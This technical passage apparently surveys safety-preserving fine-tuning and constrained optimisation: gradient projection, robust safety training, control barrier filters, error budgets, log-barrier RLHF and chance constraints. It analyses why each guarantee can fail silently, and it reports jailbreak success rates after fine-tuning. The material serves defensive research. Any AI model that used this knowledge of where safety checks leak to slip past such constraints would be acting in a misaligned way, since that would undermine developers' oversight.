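| No projection | 1.57 | 73.43 | 63.60 |
| Found once | 1.50 | 74.93 | 65.07 |
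| Refreshed every 10 steps | 2.91 | 72.93 | 65.04 |
| Refreshed every 5 steps | 3.35 | 72.79 | 72.64 |
| Refreshed every 2 steps | 3.49 | 72.36 | 80.59 |

On SimpleQA, directions found once gave no protection, while refreshing them every five steps prevented the loss. On MMLU, however, directions found once gave the best score, so refreshing them doesn't help every ability. Refreshing also takes time, and OGPSA lengthened supervised safety training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

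Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to safety in *ASCENT*. Every 16 steps, ASCENT recalculates the gradient of a safety score for each weight matrix and keeps the gradient's strongest components. It first takes a small step that directly improves safety. In the task updates that follow, it shrinks the components that would reduce safety and leaves those that would improve it unchanged. The researchers chose the interval by comparing old and recomputed directions. After 16 steps, the similarity was still above 0.8 (where 1 means identical) for all four models on all four tasks.

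They compared ASCENT with four methods that choose what to protect before training begins. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in JailbreakBench that succeeded, averaged over the four fine-tuning tasks:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 24.0 | 25.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.5 | 30.9 |
| SaLoRA | 32.1 | 28.4 |
| GuardSpace | 30.3 | 27.5 |
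| SPA | 30.0 | 28.6 |
| SafeLoRA | 29.0 | 28.1 |
| ASCENT | 6.6 | 8.9 |

The four fixed methods prevented only part of the damage. On Llama, the success rate rose by 9.5 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 5.0 to 8.1 points with these methods. This protection is much weaker than GuardSpace's own test suggested, though that test used an older model and a different measure.

ASCENT left both models far safer than they were before fine-tuning, mostly because it also trains for safety. When Qi and colleagues added its parts one at a time, the initial safety step lowered the success rate by 13.4 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Shrinking the harmful components of task updates lowered it by another 6.8 points, and periodic recalculation by another 4.2. Each recalculation also adds a safety step, so fresher directions explain at most part of that last reduction. The average success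 rate was 5.5% with recalculation every 4 steps and 11.7% with recalculation every 24, but the shorter interval also meant six times as many safety steps, so fresher directions again explain at most part of the difference.

Between refreshes, both methods still rely on a tangent, unlike constraints built from conservative upper bounds on harm.

### Preparing a model for later fine-tuning

Projection protects a model only if the person fine-tuning it uses the method, which a developer who publishes the weights can't ensure. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* changes the original safety training instead. Its method, FRPO, considers every policy within a set KL distance of the model and maximises the lowest average reward that any of them could have. Sabbaghi and colleagues, who developed it, show that this leads to a simple objective:

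robust reward = −τ ln(average of exp(−reward/τ))

The setting τ controls how much weight the worst answers get. As τ grows, the robust reward approaches the ordinary average. With τ = 0.2, a model whose answers all earn 0.8 has a robust reward of 0.8. A model that earns 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest has a higher average, 0.9, but a robust reward of only 0.45. The second model already gives bad answers, and later fine-tuning only has to make them more common.

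Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral models for safety with FRPO and with ordinary GRPO, then fine-tuned them in 48 ways, varying the learning rate, the length of training, the dataset and whether they used LoRA. The FRPO models kept a higher safety reward across these settings. They also learned the new task just as well, scoring 56.2% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on it, compared with 55.5% for GRPO. In the Alpaca comparison described earlier, GRPO started with the higher safety reward because it optimises the average, but it fell behind as the KL divergence grew.

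FRPO also helped preserve maths ability. Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with GRPO and with FRPO (τ = 2) both scored 73.0% on a set of competition problems. After fine-tuning on code, the GRPO version fell to 42.3% and the FRPO version to 64.5%. Their coding scores were almost identical, at 62.5% and 62.4%.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, an older technique, has a similar aim but looks for weights where small changes in any direction do little damage. Adding it to GRPO preserved more of the safety reward during GSM8K fine-tuning, though less than FRPO did. The researchers think FRPO did better because a region defined by distance between weights includes many changes that don't affect behaviour, while a KL limit restricts behaviour directly.

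The worst-case argument covers less than these results might suggest, because its KL limit applies to a whole answer, averaged over prompts. The researchers chose τ for safety training using limits of 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token, the range in which most of their fine-tuned models fell. Even at 0.02, a 100-token answer is 2 nats from the original model, well outside a limit of 0.3 for the whole answer. The support for FRPO at realistic distances therefore comes from the experiments, which used ordinary instruction, maths, code and helpfulness data rather than data chosen to remove refusals.

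## Barrier functions and where their guarantees stop

A barrier function restricts how a system may move from one state to the next, whereas trust regions, KL penalties and projections restrict how far training may change a policy. Engineers use barrier functions for machines such as robots and cars, whose state is a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. They know at least roughly the machine's dynamics, the rule that gives its next state. A proof guarantees that the machine never leaves a safe region, but only if the proof's assumptions hold exactly.

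### The condition that keeps a system safe

A barrier function h gives every state a number. It is negative in every unsafe state, and the system has to start where it is zero or more. The region where h is non-negative often has to leave out some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car 5 metres from a wall at 100 km/h hasn't hit anything, but it can't stop in time, so h must be negative there. (Log-barrier training methods are a different technique, which penalises a policy as its expected cost approaches the limit.)

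Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, state the standard condition for a system that moves in discrete steps:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state)

The rate α is above 0 and at most 1. If α is 0.1, h may lose at most a tenth of its value in one step, so the system has to slow down as it approaches the edge of the region. After t steps, h is at least (1 − α)ᵗ times its starting value, so if h starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative and the system never leaves the region.

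In continuous time, the condition lets h fall at a rate of at most αh. If h starts at or above zero, it never drops below its starting value times e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. If something pushes the system outside the region and the condition still holds there, h has to rise back towards zero.

### Certificates and filters

A barrier certificate applies only to one fixed controller, because its condition has to hold for the action that controller takes in each state. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the controller is a neural network already trained with reinforcement learning.

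A control barrier function only requires that each state in the region have at least one available action that satisfies the condition. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) includes the machine's physical limits in this requirement, so a braking force a car can't produce doesn't count.

A control barrier function can serve as a safety filter. The policy outputs an action, and the filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies the barrier condition. Because the filter checks every action, it works for any policy, including one that training has just changed completely. But if the filter's function h isn't a valid control barrier function, the system can reach a state where no available action satisfies the condition.

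### A point that must stay in a disk

Suppose a point moves in the plane and must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre. A natural barrier function is h = 1 − |x|², where |x| is the point's distance from the centre. After a step v of length d, the exact new value is:

h(x + v) = h(x) − 2x·v − d²

A filter based on the continuous-time condition uses only the gradient of h, so it leaves out d². It allows any step that satisfies:

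2x·v ≤ αh(x)

With α = 0.1 and a starting point 0.9 to the right of the centre, where h is 0.19, the condition allows a move of at most about 0.011 to the right. If the policy outputs a move of 0.06 right and 0.08 up, the filter changes it to 0.011 right and 0.08 up.

At the edge of the disk, h is zero and the filter allows a step along the tangent. But a straight step along the tangent to a circle ends outside it. If the point always takes steps of length d and moves outwards as far as the filter allows, then:

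h(next state) = (1 − α) × h(current state) − d²

Each step reduces h by d². Once h is negative, the filter requires some inward movement, and h stops falling when this movement offsets the reduction, at h = −d²/α. With d = 0.1 and α = 0.1, h stops falling at −0.1. The table follows a point that starts at the edge.

| Steps taken | h | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | −0.010 | 1.005 |
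| 2 | −0.019 | 1.009 |
| 10 | −0.065 | 1.032 |
| 30 | −0.096 | 1.047 |
| Limit | −0.100 | 1.049 |

All these steps pass the filter's check, so they are silent violations. The errors accumulate faster than the filter corrects them until h reaches −0.1, a violation ten times the error of a single step.

Checking more often shrinks the final violation more slowly than it shrinks the squared error. If the point keeps the same speed but the filter acts twice as often, d falls to 0.05, and α must also fall to 0.05 to keep the same rate per second. The loss per step falls to a quarter, but the final violation only halves, to 0.05. Reducing it to 0.001 would take a hundred times as many checks per second as the original setup.

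A larger α also reduces the violation. At α = 1 the violation is only 0.01, but the point can then approach the edge at full speed and must turn at the last moment, which a heavy machine may be unable to do.

A margin removes the violation completely. The filter can replace h with h − d²/α, which here is 0.9 − |x|². This lower function settles at −0.1 in the worst case, so the original h settles at zero. But the filter is now more cautious than necessary, because it makes the point move inwards wherever h is between 0 and 0.1, even if the point could safely have stayed where it was.

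Another remedy is to evaluate h at the predicted next state, which includes the d² term that the gradient leaves out. Finding the closest permitted action can then be a much harder optimisation problem. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (Liu, Alan and colleagues, 2025) notes that this problem is non-convex in general, but is convex and therefore efficient to solve if the barrier function is concave and the action enters the dynamics linearly. The disk example meets both conditions.

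### Bounding the discretisation gap

The same error arises when engineers check a continuous-time certificate on recorded runs. A recording contains the state only at certain moments, so engineers can calculate the barrier function's average rate of change between two of those moments but not its fastest rate. The difference between the two rates is called the discretisation gap.

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, prove that the gap is at most:

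t × M_f × (M_B × L_f + M_f × L_B)

Here, t is the longest time between recorded states, M_f is the system's highest speed, and L_f is the most that its velocity can change per unit of distance. M_B is the barrier function's steepest slope, and L_B is the most that this slope can change per unit of distance. If a point crosses the disk in a straight line at speed 1 and its state is recorded every 0.1 seconds, the bound is 0.1 × 1 × (0 + 1 × 2) = 0.2 per second. The true gap is 0.1 per second, half the bound.

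Rickard and colleagues train a neural network as the certificate and require it to satisfy the recorded version of the condition by at least this margin. For a two-dimensional model of a jet engine, they used 1,000 recorded runs and about six minutes of computing. With 99% confidence, the certificate's conditions fail on at most about 1.5% of new runs.

An earlier method needed 257,149 samples and 85 minutes on the same model, but its guarantee covered every run. However, it scales badly. Rickard and colleagues calculate that on a four-dimensional system it would need at least 10¹⁹ samples to give even a negligible level of confidence. Their method needed only 100 runs, but it could guarantee only that the failure rate was at most 21%.

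A run can break the certificate's conditions and still be safe, so these percentages are upper limits on the rate of unsafe runs. They apply only when new runs start from the same distribution of states as the recorded ones.

### Errors in the model of the dynamics

A filter also needs a model to predict what each action will do. Lutkus and colleagues study controllers that work with a learned, compressed description of the state. The computation needed for verification grows quickly with the number of dimensions, so compressing the state makes verification easier. In one test, they compress the four numbers that describe a cart balancing a pole into two.

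Let γ be the largest distance between the state the model predicts and the one that actually follows, both in compressed form. If h changes by at most L per unit of distance, each prediction can be wrong about h by at most Lγ. The condition for the real system then becomes:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state) − Lγ

This has the same form as the disk example, with Lγ in place of d², so h can fall to −Lγ/α but no lower. Lutkus and colleagues prove that the real system stays safe if every state with h ≥ −Lγ/α is safe, which means leaving a margin of Lγ/α.

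The same calculation works without compression. Within 1.1 of the disk's centre, h changes by at most 2.2 per unit of distance. If a filter evaluates h at the predicted next state and each prediction is off by at most 0.005, the violation is at most 2.2 × 0.005/0.1 = 0.11. A position error of 0.005 can therefore cause about as large a violation as the missing d² term did.

In practice, γ is hard to know because the theorem uses the largest error over all relevant states, while Lutkus and colleagues train their model to minimise an average error over recorded data. That average can be low even if the error in a rare state is large. Compression can also map a safe state and an unsafe one to the same description. The method must then treat both as unsafe, which shrinks the guaranteed region.

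Disturbances such as wind call for a similar margin. Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, require the predicted h to exceed the usual minimum by L times the largest possible disturbance. If wind can move the point in the disk by up to 0.01 per step, the margin is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. The filter uses this one number instead of checking every possible gust.

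A fixed worst-case margin can be larger than necessary when the uncertainty comes from unknown constants that the system could learn. Liu and colleagues estimate these constants while the system runs. Their filter leaves room for disturbances, the remaining error in the estimates, and changes in the estimates between steps. The allowance for estimation error shrinks as new data rules out more possible values. The guarantee holds even if the estimates don't converge to the true values, but the true values must lie within the range the engineers assumed at the start.

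In a cruise control simulation with a decision every 0.1 seconds, a car had a target speed of 30 metres per second but had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind another car travelling at 22. The controller did not have values for its own car's air resistance or the other car's speed. The car broke the distance limit without a filter, but kept to it with the adaptive filter under the simulated disturbances. A filter with fixed worst-case margins also kept the car safe, but reacted more slowly and needed harder braking from about seven seconds onwards.

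Liu and colleagues assume that the car measures its speed and distance without error, and that only the constants in the model are unknown. An effect the equations leave out, such as ice reducing the available braking force, would need its own margin.

### Between the sampled states

For complicated systems, engineers often train a neural network to act as the barrier function. Training checks the barrier condition only at a finite set of states, so the result is a candidate that may violate the condition anywhere between those states.

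One way to cover the gaps is to sample densely. If every state is within a distance η of a sample, and the quantity in the condition changes by at most K per unit of distance, then the condition holds everywhere as long as it holds at each sample with a margin of Kη. But the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with 10 points along each axis has 100 points in two dimensions. The state of a six-jointed robot arm has 12 dimensions, an angle and a speed for each joint, so its grid would have a trillion points.

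*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of samples needed by using them as the corners of triangles, or of their higher-dimensional equivalents. The barrier function is linear on each triangle. If the barrier condition holds at the corners by a large enough margin for the triangle's size, it holds everywhere inside. Samples therefore need to be dense only where the condition is nearly violated.

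Strong and colleagues tested the method on two-dimensional systems. In one, it found a larger safe region than a comparison method that was given the dynamics. The standard way of forming the triangles becomes difficult beyond six dimensions, though newer algorithms can handle up to 17.

The allowance for error also rules out some safe systems. Strong and colleagues point out that the method requires every state on the region's edge to move strictly inwards at the next step. A system that rotates the disk about its centre never leaves it, but the method can't certify the disk for that system, however many samples it uses.

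The main alternative to dense sampling is counterexample-guided synthesis. After each round of training, a verification algorithm searches the whole region for a state that violates the condition. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data and the network is trained again. The process ends when the search proves that no such state exists.

The verifier that Shakhesi and colleagues use divides the region into boxes. It finds the best action for the middle of each box, then tries to prove that this action works throughout the box. If the proof fails, it splits the box and tries again. To make sure the search ends, it stops splitting boxes below a set size and treats any that still fail as possible counterexamples. It may therefore reject a valid barrier function, but it never accepts an invalid one.

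Shakhesi and colleagues also deal with a circular problem in training. The condition has to hold only where h is non-negative, but that region is unknown until h has been trained. Earlier methods enforced the condition throughout a region chosen in advance, which can make the final safe region unnecessarily small.

### Verifying larger networks

Verification has usually been the slowest part of this process, which has kept the networks small. Vertovec and colleagues speed it up with linear bound propagation. They divide the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. For each piece, they calculate linear functions that bound the network's output, its gradient and the system's dynamics from above and below.

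These bounds give a lower and an upper limit for the quantity in the barrier condition. If the lower limit is never negative on a piece, the condition holds there. If the upper limit is negative at a state where h is certain to be non-negative, that state is a counterexample. When the bounds are too loose to show either, the algorithm splits the piece along its longest edge and calculates tighter bounds. Unlike the tangent in CPO, these linear approximations account for their own error, so they can't cause an undetected violation.

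The table gives results for six trained networks on an ordinary desktop computer. It compares them with results from dReal, a solver that works with the exact nonlinear condition.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Pieces examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
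| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | – |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | – |

The method verified the condition over the whole state space in all six cases. Where dReal also finished, the new method was more than 300 times faster. But the systems were small, such as a point in the plane and a cart with a pole. Verification took from 2 seconds to 36 minutes for networks with the same two layers of 64 neurons, so verification time depends heavily on the system as well as the network.

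Full verification removes only the errors between sampled states. Vertovec and colleagues verify the continuous-time condition for dynamics given by known equations. In the disk example, h = 1 − |x|² satisfies this condition everywhere, since the point can always stay still or move inwards. A verifier would correctly approve it, but a filter that acts in steps of 0.1 could still let the point leave the disk.

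### When the policy or the surroundings change

A certificate for a fixed controller no longer applies once training changes that controller. The change affects the guarantee in the same way as a model error. If the new policy puts the next state within 0.005 of where the old one would have, the violation in the disk example is again at most 0.11.

A trust region usually limits the average change in action probabilities. This isn't enough to preserve a barrier certificate, which requires a limit on how much the next state can change from any state the system may be in. Even if the total variation between the old and new policies is at most 0.01 in every state, the new policy can take a completely different action 1% of the time. Engineers therefore have to verify the certificate again after each update or use a filter that checks every action.

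A certificate can also become invalid even if the policy doesn't change. Lv and colleagues consider an obstacle that appears after deployment, for example in a mine where a machine follows the same routes every day. The certificate may still give the obstacle's location a safe value, because that location was safe during training.

Their method draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the old policy and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, it goes through three stages until one succeeds:

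1. It keeps the policy and adjusts only the last layer of the certificate's network, which is a linear programming problem.
2. It adjusts the policy and the certificate's last layer together.
3. It retrains both from scratch, but only for the box.

A final check must confirm that the old and new certificates are compatible wherever the system can enter or leave the box. Otherwise, the system could satisfy each certificate separately and still reach an unsafe state.

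Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four simulated control tasks. The table gives the times for the first three. Retraining the whole controller and certificate succeeded only for the first obstacle, and on the pendulum task it didn't succeed even for the first within the two-hour limit.

| Task | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first | Repair, second | Repair, third |
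|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 s | 14 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 54 s | 11 s |
| Mountain Car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 29 s | 29 s |
| Pendulum | Failed | 932 s | 83 s | 86 s |

The local repair succeeded for every obstacle. The paper reports an average speed-up of 17.3 times, but this covers only the three cases in which full retraining worked, where the speed-ups ranged from about 3 to 26 times. Later repairs were mostly faster because each one started from the previous repaired certificate. After five obstacles, the average reward had fallen by 16.2%.

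On Mountain Car and Pendulum, shrinking the box to 0.6 times its default size made the repair fail because it left too little room to steer around the obstacle. Enlarging the box to 1.4 times the default size made local retraining necessary, which took about 7 minutes on Mountain Car and 14 on Pendulum.

Lv and colleagues also compared the repair with shielding, which monitors the system as it runs and overrides unsafe actions. Over 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, shielding intervened 1,354 times and took 573 seconds in total, compared with 96 seconds for the repair. Shielding succeeded in 97% of runs, and the repaired system in all 200.

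Shielding may still be better for an obstacle that soon disappears, since a repair is worthwhile only when the system meets the same obstacle repeatedly. During a repair, the system has only the old certificate, which doesn't cover the new obstacle. The repair for the first obstacle on the pendulum task took more than 15 minutes, and a real machine would have to stop or rely on another safeguard during that time.

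## Setting an error budget before training

Each of the margins that make a barrier function reliable covers a known source of error, such as wind or inaccuracy in a learned dynamics model. Developers can do the same for a limit on expected cost by setting an error budget, which divides the tolerated violation among the sources of error. They set it before training starts so that nobody can later shrink an allowance to let a high-reward policy pass.

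### A ledger for one constraint

Suppose the cost limit is 0.10, meaning harm in at most 10% of runs. For each source of error, the developer estimates how far the true cost could exceed the value used in the check, and subtracts that amount from the limit:

| Entry | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost limit | 0.10 |
| Approximation (curvature and state shift) | −0.02 |
| Sampling | −0.01 |
| Errors in the cost model | −0.02 |
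| Limit enforced in training | 0.05 |

The sampling entry covers batches that by chance contain less harm than the policy causes on average. The cost-model entry covers harm that a learned score misses, for example if an audit finds that it overlooks up to two harmful runs in every hundred. If no error exceeds its allowance, the true cost stays within 0.10, even if all three reach their maximum in the same update. CPO's cost shaping also leaves a margin, but bases its size on a learned model of risk rather than on these errors. Held-out tests and conformal calibration can later show whether an allowance was large enough.

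Each entry in the error budget takes different resources to reduce. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of outcomes between 0 and 1, about 15,000 runs guarantee with 95% confidence that the measured cost is no more than 0.01 too low. Halving that margin to 0.005 takes four times as many runs. Halving the step length cuts the approximation error to a quarter, but training then needs about twice as many updates. Reducing errors in the cost model requires better labels, because more runs and shorter steps don't affect them.

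The confidence level also has to cover all of training. A check that is right 99% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 independent updates. To keep the total failure probability at 5%, the developer can allow each update 1/300 of that 5%, which raises the requirement from 15,000 runs per update to about 43,500.

### Replacing the tangent with an upper bound

The approximation entry can be a fixed amount, or the check can calculate it for each step. Let θ be the policy's parameters and g the expected cost minus the enforced limit, so that g is negative while the policy is within the limit. If the gradient of g changes by at most M per unit of distance, then:

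g(θ + Δ) ≤ g(θ) + ∇g·Δ + (M/2)|Δ|²

Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, call a function with this property M-smooth. The last term is the earlier bound on the tangent's error, with M in place of L.

Take g = −0.05, a slope of 1 in the direction of the step, and M = 10. The tangent permits a step of 0.05, which may overshoot the limit by as much as 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125. The upper bound permits a step of only 0.041, but the policy can't exceed the limit after that step.

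The longer step would also have been safe with the ledger's fixed allowance of 0.02, which covers the curvature error of any step up to 0.063. A developer who uses the upper bound can instead add that 0.02 back to the enforced limit, which makes g equal to −0.07 and permits a step of 0.055. Calculating the error for each step therefore wastes less of the budget than a fixed allowance, if M is right.

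The table shows what happens if the true M is 10 but the developer assumes another value. The last column is the highest possible value of g after the step.

| Assumed M | Permitted step | Worst-case g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tangent) | 0.050 | +0.013 |
| 2 | 0.048 | +0.009 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.029 | −0.017 |
| 20,000 | 0.002 | −0.048 |

Overestimating M by a factor of five shortens the step by 30%, while underestimating it by the same factor can lead to an undetected constraint violation.

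### Finding M for a neural network

Ni and Kamgarpour give a formula for costs between −1 and 1 per step:

M = (M_g² + M_h)/(1 − γ)²

M_g is the largest possible gradient of any action's log-probability, and M_h is the largest possible second derivative. This M applies to the true expected cost, so it covers state shift as well as curvature. But if M_g and M_h are both 1 and γ is 0.99, M is 20,000, the value in the table's last row. Developers rarely know M_g or M_h for a deep network, and either may be infinite over all possible parameters.

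The alternative is to measure curvature and add a safety factor. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) explain why curvature is hard to measure in large models. Finding the largest curvature can take hundreds of iterations, and fast attention software usually lacks the second derivatives this requires. Most studies have therefore used networks of about 10 million parameters.

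Kalra and colleagues measure curvature only along the direction of the proposed update. They double or halve the learning rate until they bracket the value at which the update starts to increase the loss, then narrow the range by bisection. They divide 2 by that learning rate to get the curvature measure. The search usually takes five or six forward passes, which makes it practical for models with billions of parameters.

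Kalra and colleagues found that curvature kept rising during training in OLMo-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. A value of M measured early can therefore become too low, so developers would need to measure it again. A second version of the method measures the curvature of one loss while the model trains on another. Kalra and colleagues use it to see how fine-tuning affects the pre-training loss, and developers could run the same search with a loss on stored safe answers. But a measurement on stored text still doesn't account for state shift.

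### Log-barrier training

A log barrier builds the margin into the training objective. For a constraint g ≤ 0, *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) gives the standard penalty, −η ln(−g), where η sets its strength. Since −g is the margin that remains, the policy maximises:

reward + η × ln(margin)

The logarithm goes to minus infinity as the margin goes to zero. If each unit of movement adds 1 to the reward and takes 1 from the margin, the best policy keeps a margin of exactly η. Lowering η brings the solution closer to that of the original constrained problem.

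In the gradient, the safety term has a weight of η/margin. With η = 0.05, this weight is 0.1 at a margin of 0.5 and 10 at a margin of 0.005, so the push away from the limit grows as the policy approaches it. A long step could still jump over the limit, so Ni and Kamgarpour also restrict the step length to at most:

margin/(√(M × margin) + 2 × slope)

With M = 10 and a slope of 1, this allows a step of 0.018 when the margin is 0.05 and 0.0022 when the margin is 0.005. No update can use more than half the remaining margin, so no single step can cross the limit.

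Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy their method uses during training stays within the safety limits. The number of runs it needs to get within ε of the best reward grows as ε⁻⁶, versus ε⁻⁴ for a comparable method that guarantees zero violation only on average. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of runs by 64 rather than 16.

### A log barrier for human feedback

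Ni and Kamgarpour assume every run comes with numerical rewards and costs. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces these numbers with people's yes-or-no judgments. Its method, ZO-LBPG, requires the average harmlessness of a policy's answers to stay above a threshold, and the margin is the difference between that average and the threshold.

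Each update starts with answers from the current policy, which people judge as harmless or not. ZO-LBPG estimates the margin from these judgments and subtracts a confidence allowance. It then changes the parameters slightly in many random directions and generates a second answer with each changed policy. People compare the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and ZO-LBPG estimates the gradient from their comparisons. "Zeroth-order" refers to this use of comparisons instead of derivatives. People also see the changed policies' answers, so the safety guarantee covers those policies too.

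The proof divides the permitted error in advance. For the margin, a third covers error from cutting runs off at a finite length, a third covers bias from having a finite number of evaluators, and a third covers sampling error. For the gradient, each of these sources gets a quarter, and the last quarter covers error from using small but finite parameter changes. The proof also divides the total failure probability equally among the updates, then among the estimates within each update. The margin must be estimated more accurately than the gradient because the log barrier divides by the margin.

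The guarantee requires training to start from a policy that meets every limit by a known margin. People's answers must follow a known formula that links differences in quality to the probability of each choice, and the developer must know M. Near a limit, some change in the parameters must improve every constraint that is close to failing.

Up to constants and logarithms, ZO-LBPG needs ε⁻⁶ + d³ε⁻⁵ runs and ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷ human judgments, where d is the number of trained parameters. For ordinary networks, the terms with d dominate. Chen and colleagues stress that the leading terms, ε⁻⁶ and ε⁻⁸, don't depend on d, but these are larger only when ε is below about 1/d³ for runs and 1/d⁵ for judgments.

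Chen and colleagues first tested the method against a primal-dual baseline on a synthetic task with 18 parameters and three constraints, using ten seeds and 2,000 updates. The starting policy's reward was about 1.44 below the best achievable.

| Noise in judgments | Method | Policies over a limit | Smallest margin | Final reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.081 | 0.58 |
| Low | Primal-dual | 66.6% | −0.118 | 0.08 |
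| High | ZO-LBPG | 0% | 0.127 | 0.93 |
| High | Primal-dual | 68.9% | −0.179 | 0.18 |

The slightly changed policies that ZO-LBPG ran to estimate gradients also stayed within the limits, with a margin of at least 0.048. But the method closed only 60% of the initial reward gap with low noise and 35% with high noise.

They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 300 updates with a single limit on harm. ZO-LBPG raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while its margin fell from 0.89 to about 0.17. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies had a negative estimated margin, the lowest being −0.51. Its policies within the limit still had an average helpfulness score of 2.86. ZO-LBPG's smallest estimated margin was 0.025. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.05, so noise alone could produce a value that low among hundreds of policies whose true margin was near 0.17.

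The theorem doesn't certify these runs. It bounds the total failure probability by the number of updates times the failure probability of each, which gives 300 × 0.1 = 30 for the language model and 2,000 × 0.05 = 100 for the synthetic task. Both bounds exceed 1, so they guarantee nothing. Splitting a total failure probability of 0.1 across the language model's 300 updates would have widened the confidence allowances by about half. The researchers also set M to five times the largest curvature they had measured, which gave M = 0.5 on the synthetic task. The formula gives 44 even if M_g² + M_h is only 1.

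The method is also far from practical with human evaluators. The language-model run trained only eight parameters, yet its settings imply about 157 million judgments. Chen and colleagues simulated these judgments with learned reward and harm models. The simulated evaluators followed the assumed formula exactly, so the cost-model error in the budget was zero by construction.

### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

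A model can meet a limit on average harm and still fail severely on a few prompts. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) instead limits the share of safety examples on which fine-tuning makes a model noticeably worse. Of 5,000 stored safe answers to prompts, at most 5% may lose more than 0.1 nats of log-probability, which is about a 10% relative fall in probability. A limit on how often something happens is called a chance constraint.

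Counting examples gives no useful gradient because the count changes in jumps. Entesari and Fazlyab replace each example's 0 or 1 with a ramp that is never lower:

max(1 + 10 × (fall − 0.1), 0)

The average of this quantity must be at most 0.05. Any model that meets this condition also meets the chance constraint on the stored examples, so the replacement is conservative.

With these settings, however, the ramp simplifies to 10 times the fall in log-probability, or zero if the log-probability rises. The constraint therefore limits the average fall to 0.005 nats, counting rises as zero. A model that loses 0.006 nats on every example violates this limit, even though no example comes near 0.1. The constraint also gives every worsened example the same weight in the gradient, so it doesn't focus on the worst cases, as the paper's method is meant to.

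To enforce the constraint, the method treats it as a barrier function over the model's parameters. If ordinary fine-tuning would raise g too fast, a filter changes the direction of the update by the smallest amount that satisfies:

rate of change of g ≤ −κg

As in the disk example, this continuous-time condition doesn't guarantee safety when training takes finite steps. It also requires exact values of g and its gradient. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to 1 divided by the learning rate, which lets the tangent prediction reach zero in a single update. This is the same tangent check as in the example with g = −0.05, where a step of 0.05 could overshoot by 0.0125.

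The paper suggests adding a buffer to g to allow for sampling noise. The buffer would also have to cover curvature, which would require about 0.009 in the same example. Sampling noise is likely to be large because each estimate of g uses only 10 safety examples. If 5% of all safety examples are over the threshold, about 60% of these batches contain no examples over it. The experiments also use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update, so the model may not move in the direction given by the filter.

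Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on fine-tuning data in which half the examples were harmful. The table shows the results for GSM8K, with the percentage of harmful answers followed by maths accuracy:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Chance-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0 / 17.0 | 63.7 / 63.3 | 36.0 / 26.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6 / 25.0 | 68.1 / 30.0 | 54.8 / 32.5 |
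| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6 / 17.5 | 89.4 / 35.5 | 79.4 / 26.8 |

The method kept harm close to its starting level on all three models. On Qwen-3.5-4B, this sacrificed most of the possible gain in maths, and the constraint roughly doubled the time per training step. The starting level was high, especially for Llama, and the constraint only prevents a model from becoming worse than its reference. The constraint also scores stored answers instead of the model's own, and this gap should be counted in the error budget as cost-model error.

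### Small updates that add up

As with a moving anchor, a limit on each update doesn't limit the total change. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation*, illustrate this with a Gaussian policy whose spread stays fixed while its mean moves by the same vector v at every update. With a standard deviation of 1, each update has a KL divergence of |v|²/2 from the one before. After K updates the mean has moved by Kv, so the divergence from the starting policy is K²|v|²/2. For |v| = 0.1:

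| Updates | KL of latest update | Sum of all updates' KL | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 50 |

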